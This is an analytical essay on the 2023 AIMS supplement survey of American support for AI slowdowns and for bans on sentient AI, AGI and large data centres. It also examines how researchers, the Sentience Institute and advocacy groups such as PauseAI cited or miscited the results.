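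In one respect, support for banning sentient AI should be more stable than support for banning slaughterhouses. Most Americans eat meat, so a fuller description of a slaughterhouse ban reminds them of something they would lose. In 2023, few people believed they owned or used a sentient machine, so a ban on making one would have seemed to take nothing from them. Support for a six-month pause was only about three points lower when the supplement presented the critics' case than when it presented the signatories' case. But people know far less about artificial sentience than about meat, and their views may change more as they learn. Support might also fall if they came to think the ban would cover the chatbots they use every day.

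A ban can attract support for reasons its best-known advocates do not share. In 2022, 48% of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, voted to ban new slaughterhouses within the city limits. The group behind the measure objected to having a slaughterhouse nearby but did not oppose them elsewhere. A coalition for banning sentient AI could be just as mixed, and might split over the details. People who fear sentient AI could accept a sentient machine that was securely under human control, whereas Metzinger would still object if it might suffer.

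Repeating the AIMS statement can't show how firm the support is. Rethink Priorities distinguishes direct replication, which repeats the same procedure, from conceptual replication, which tests the same idea in another way. The AIMS waves are close to direct replications, so they give good reason to expect that most Americans with an opinion would support the ban again if shown the same sentence. Other teams have begun to use different questions. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI researchers as well as the public, and used the term "subjective experience" where AIMS has "sentience". A closer test of support for the ban would follow the slaughterhouse study by giving people the case for and against, telling them which products and research the ban would stop, and asking them to explain their answer.

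## How researchers and advocates have used the results

In the fullest scholarly analysis of the supplement, Bullock and colleagues examined whether people who supported a slowdown or a ban differed from everyone else in how much they trusted governments, companies and AI, and in how dangerous they thought AI was.

### Who wanted restrictions

Bullock and colleagues condensed six questions into two scores for each respondent. The slowdown score averages the answers about public campaigns and the two opposing statements about regulation. The ban score averages the answers about smarter-than-human AGI, large data centres and sentient AI. The scores had a correlation of 0.64 (1 would be a perfect match), so people who wanted a slowdown also tended to want bans.

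Averaging three answers gives a steadier measure than using one, but it hides views specific to sentience. Someone who wants to prevent machines from suffering and someone who fears superintelligence could have the same ban score.

The researchers then used regression to compare people who differ in one characteristic but are alike in the others in the model. They added the characteristics in three steps.

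| Characteristics in the model | Variation in slowdown score explained | Variation in ban score explained |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, politics and exposure to AI | 8% | 6% |
| The same, plus trust | 28% | 20% |
| The same, plus trust and perceived risk | 46% | 46% |

Demographics and politics explained very little of people's support for AI slowdowns and bans in 2023. Women and older people were slightly more supportive of both, and conservatives were slightly more supportive of bans. Education made no difference.

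Perceived risk, the average of the four questions on extinction and harm, was by far the strongest predictor, with standardized regression coefficients of 0.49 for slowdowns and 0.59 for bans. If two otherwise similar people were 1.6 points apart on perceived risk, the more worried one would typically score about 0.8 points higher on slowdowns and 1.0 points higher on bans, all on seven-point scales.

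Some of that link may come from the questionnaire itself. Agreeing with any of the risk or ban statements raises a person's score, so people who tend to agree with everything score high on both. This tendency affects the slowdown score less because it includes the statement opposing regulation, which is scored in reverse. This could partly explain why perceived risk predicts support for bans better than support for slowdowns. Bullock and colleagues checked whether a single common factor could account for most of the variation in their measures. It accounted for 37%, below the conventional limit of 50%, but they acknowledge that this check is not definitive.

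People who trusted AI technology more were less supportive of both slowdowns and bans. Those who trusted AI companies more were also less supportive of slowdowns, but the link between trust in companies and support for bans disappeared after controlling for perceived risk. People who trust AI companies may oppose bans mainly because they see less danger, though seeing less danger could equally lead them to trust the companies.

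Respondents who trusted governments more tended to be less supportive of slowdowns (a correlation of −0.28) and bans (−0.20). People who trust governments also tend to trust companies and AI, and people who trust those tend to oppose restrictions. Bullock and colleagues write in their abstract that "individuals with higher trust in government favor regulation", which is wrong as a plain description of the respondents.

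Trust in governments goes with more support for slowdowns and bans only when trust in companies and trust in AI are held constant, and the association is small, at 0.16 for slowdowns and 0.12 for bans. These figures use an index in which two of the three questions are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. With only the question about trust, both figures fall to 0.08. People who trust the government are therefore a poor starting point for campaigners looking for supporters.

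The analysis is exploratory, and the data come from one survey at one time. Fear of AI may lead people to support bans, or a general dislike of AI may cause both the fear and the support. Bullock and colleagues say it would take experiments to tell which. They also describe support for slowing or banning AI as strong, but the average scores were 4.79 and 4.71, slightly below the 5 that means "somewhat agree".

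### The case made by the survey's own team

The Sentience Institute drew bolder conclusions in its policy post. It argued that people concerned about AI safety could expect to be "relatively successful with strong proposals for risk mitigation". It reasoned that public opinion influences politicians and that Americans seemed willing to consider even bans, which it called a "punitive and blunt tool". It also warned of a backlash if policies were much more lenient or more extreme than the public wanted.

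The Sentience Institute wrote in its post that it believed Americans were "accurately detecting" possible long-term catastrophes from AI. But about a quarter of the same respondents thought superintelligence already existed in 2023, which casts doubt on that view.

The Sentience Institute was also selective about which results it treated with caution. In the supplement, 71% of respondents supported a global ban on AI-enhanced humans and 72% supported a ban on robot–human hybrids. The institute advised readers to scrutinise these results because they might reflect unease about advanced AI in general, and it wanted more research before anyone based policy on them. The same unease could explain the support for banning smarter-than-human AGI and large data centres, but the institute presented those results as support for specific policies.

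*AI's Moment is Here. Let's Get it Right*, a 2023 article in the magazine Humanist Perspectives, went further and told AI laboratories to take the results as a warning. The writer is almost certainly Bullock, because the article refers to a study of machine evolution as the writer's own, and the Institute's post credits that study to Bullock and colleagues. He also told safety researchers that the public now shared many of their concerns, and he took this as a sign that their efforts to raise awareness had worked. But the supplement's questions on safety policy were new to AIMS, so its results cannot show whether anyone had changed their mind.

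The article also describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposals, which include shutting down all large computing clusters and being willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The writer concludes that the public generally supports such efforts. The supplement found majority support for a ban on large data centres, but the survey statement did not mention airstrikes or any other means of enforcement. People who support a ban may well oppose the measures needed to impose it on another country.

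### What gets lost in citation

The Humanist Perspectives article gives lower percentages than the Institute's other publications, apparently because it includes people with no opinion in the total. Both give 69% support for the six-month pause, a percentage that was always based on all respondents. Comparing the two sets of figures gives a rough estimate of how many people had no opinion on each statement.

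| Statement | Agreement, people with an opinion | Agreement, everyone | Implied share with no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public campaigns to slow AI | 71.3% | 64% | 10% |
| Regulation that slows AI | 71.0% | 64% | 10% |
| Ban on smarter-than-human AGI | 62.9% | 57% | 9% |
| Global ban on large data centres | 64.4% | 56% | 13% |
| Global ban on sentient AI | 69.5% | 59% | 15% |
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | 47.9% | 44% | 8% |

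Every policy in the table has the support of a majority of the whole sample, but the ranking depends on whether people with no opinion are included. Excluding them raises apparent support most for the proposals that the public knows least about. Without them, the pause appears slightly less popular than campaigns or regulation, and the ban on sentient AI appears almost level with campaigns and regulation. With everyone included, the pause leads by five points and the ban on sentient AI falls five points behind campaigns and regulation.

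Publications put 2023 support for a ban on sentient AI at 59%, 61.5%, 69% and 70%. The 61.5% comes from the main survey and the other three figures from the supplement. Anyone who read the figures in the wrong order could think opinion had shifted sharply within the year.

In one paragraph of its press release, the Sentience Institute combines results from the supplement and the main survey without saying which came from which. The 69% support for a ban on sentient AI is from the supplement, while the main survey found that 71% thought sentient AIs deserve respect and 38% favoured legal rights for them. The Institute also reports that support for banning "sentience-related AI technologies" had risen significantly since 2021. A reader would naturally take 69% as the new level, but the figure comparable with 2021 is 61.5%.

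Anthis and colleagues report results from the two 2023 surveys together in an abstract that gives a total sample of 3,500. That total combines three separate surveys, and only the supplement's 1,099 respondents answered the question about smarter-than-human AGI.

The trade press article *Concern over AI increasing since emergence of ChatGPT* (Williams, 2023) repeated the Institute's press release almost word for word, including its misprint on whether developers can control their AI.

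Other slips misstate what people answered. In its policy post, the Sentience Institute wrote that 48% "are concerned that" AI is likely to cause human extinction. Those people had agreed that it is likely, which is different from being concerned, since a person can worry about a disaster they consider unlikely. The post and the Humanist Perspectives article also call two years the "modal", or most common, guess for the arrival of AGI, but two years was the median. The most common answer was probably that AGI already existed, which 34% of people gave.

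PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, keeps a list of evidence called *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*. The list includes the supplement's figures for campaigns, regulation, the pause and the AGI ban, but doesn't give the date of the survey or mention the people left out. It also omits the ban on sentient AI, which had more support than the AGI ban. This may be because PauseAI is more concerned with dangers to humans.

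Leaving out the base can mislead readers who compare entries on PauseAI's list. The supplement found 62.9% support for an AGI ban. Another poll on the list, by the AI Policy Institute, found 49% in favour of an international treaty banning smarter-than-human AI and 20% against. Those in favour made up 71% of the people who took a side, so on a similar basis the supplement found less support, although its listed figure is higher.

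Some academics have used the results more carefully. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) recommends halting or slowing research that directly aims to build conscious AI, much as Metzinger proposed. As evidence of public support, it cites the 61.5% who supported a ban on sentient AI, names the 2023 AIMS survey and gives the 2021 figure for comparison. It calls the change an increase, although it narrowly missed statistical significance. The paper's proposal is narrower than the survey's ban, which covered all development of sentient AI, but people who support the ban would probably accept the proposal.

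The Institute could prevent some of the confusion by changing how it asks people to cite its data. Pauketat and colleagues recommend a reference that gives the survey's name and the year 2023, but not the wave. According to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026), the Institute ran another wave in 2025 "along with a supplement", so "the AIMS supplement" no longer identifies the 2023 data on its own.

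### Polls as an argument for policy

The Sentience Institute used its results to predict which proposals could succeed, while other campaigners use polls to make a moral point. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, co-founder Anthony Aguirre said that the race towards smarter-than-human AI was "wildly out of step with what the public wants" and that nobody building these systems had been asking humanity whether this was OK.

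Aguirre has a point, because a few companies control a technology that could affect everyone. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) also see surveys as a way to give a voice to the people AI will affect. But campaigners who want policy to follow public opinion on superintelligence should either accept it on other issues too or give a reason, beyond the poll numbers, for trusting the majority on this one. For example, Dreksler and colleagues cite a UK survey from December 2022 in which 86% of adults considered police use of facial recognition beneficial, though many critics oppose it because of bias and threats to civil liberties.

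The prediction that strong proposals will succeed has less support. Dreksler and colleagues point out that surveys seldom present a policy's trade-offs, and that too little research has examined how people rank AI against other political issues or whether their views affect what they do. In a 2021 survey of eleven countries, 51% of respondents supported replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. Yet AI candidates, and people who promised to let AI make their decisions, have won few votes in elections.

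Fernandez and colleagues raise a similar doubt about support for AI welfare, noting that many people dislike factory farming but few stop buying animal products.

Legislators could also have ignored public support for a pause at little political risk, because voters cared more about other issues. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), an overview of some 28 surveys, confirms that most people supported a pause on some AI development but reports that fewer than 1% considered AI the most important political issue.

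Using polls is easier to justify when they correct mistaken beliefs about public opinion. The writer in Humanist Perspectives had expected Americans to show little support for AI safety regulation because of their pro-market leanings, and called the results "a bit of a shock". The Metaculus forecasters had underestimated support for the ban on sentient AI by 33 points. Politicians who make the same mistake may keep quiet about policies their voters would welcome. Climate researchers already compare actual support for climate action with how much support people think there is, and Dreksler and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI.

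Campaigners now have more recent figures. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* presents its own survey, in which 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race, compared with 51.5% in the supplement. After Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about it. Common Dreams reported that 68% were in favour. This poll is a better guide to the bill's prospects than responses to a general statement from 2023, but it does not show how many people would change their vote over the bill.

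*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking directly about human extinction will not build the movement needed to make politicians act. The supplement provides limited support for this claim, because its respondents agreed more readily with the milder statements about harm than with the one about extinction.
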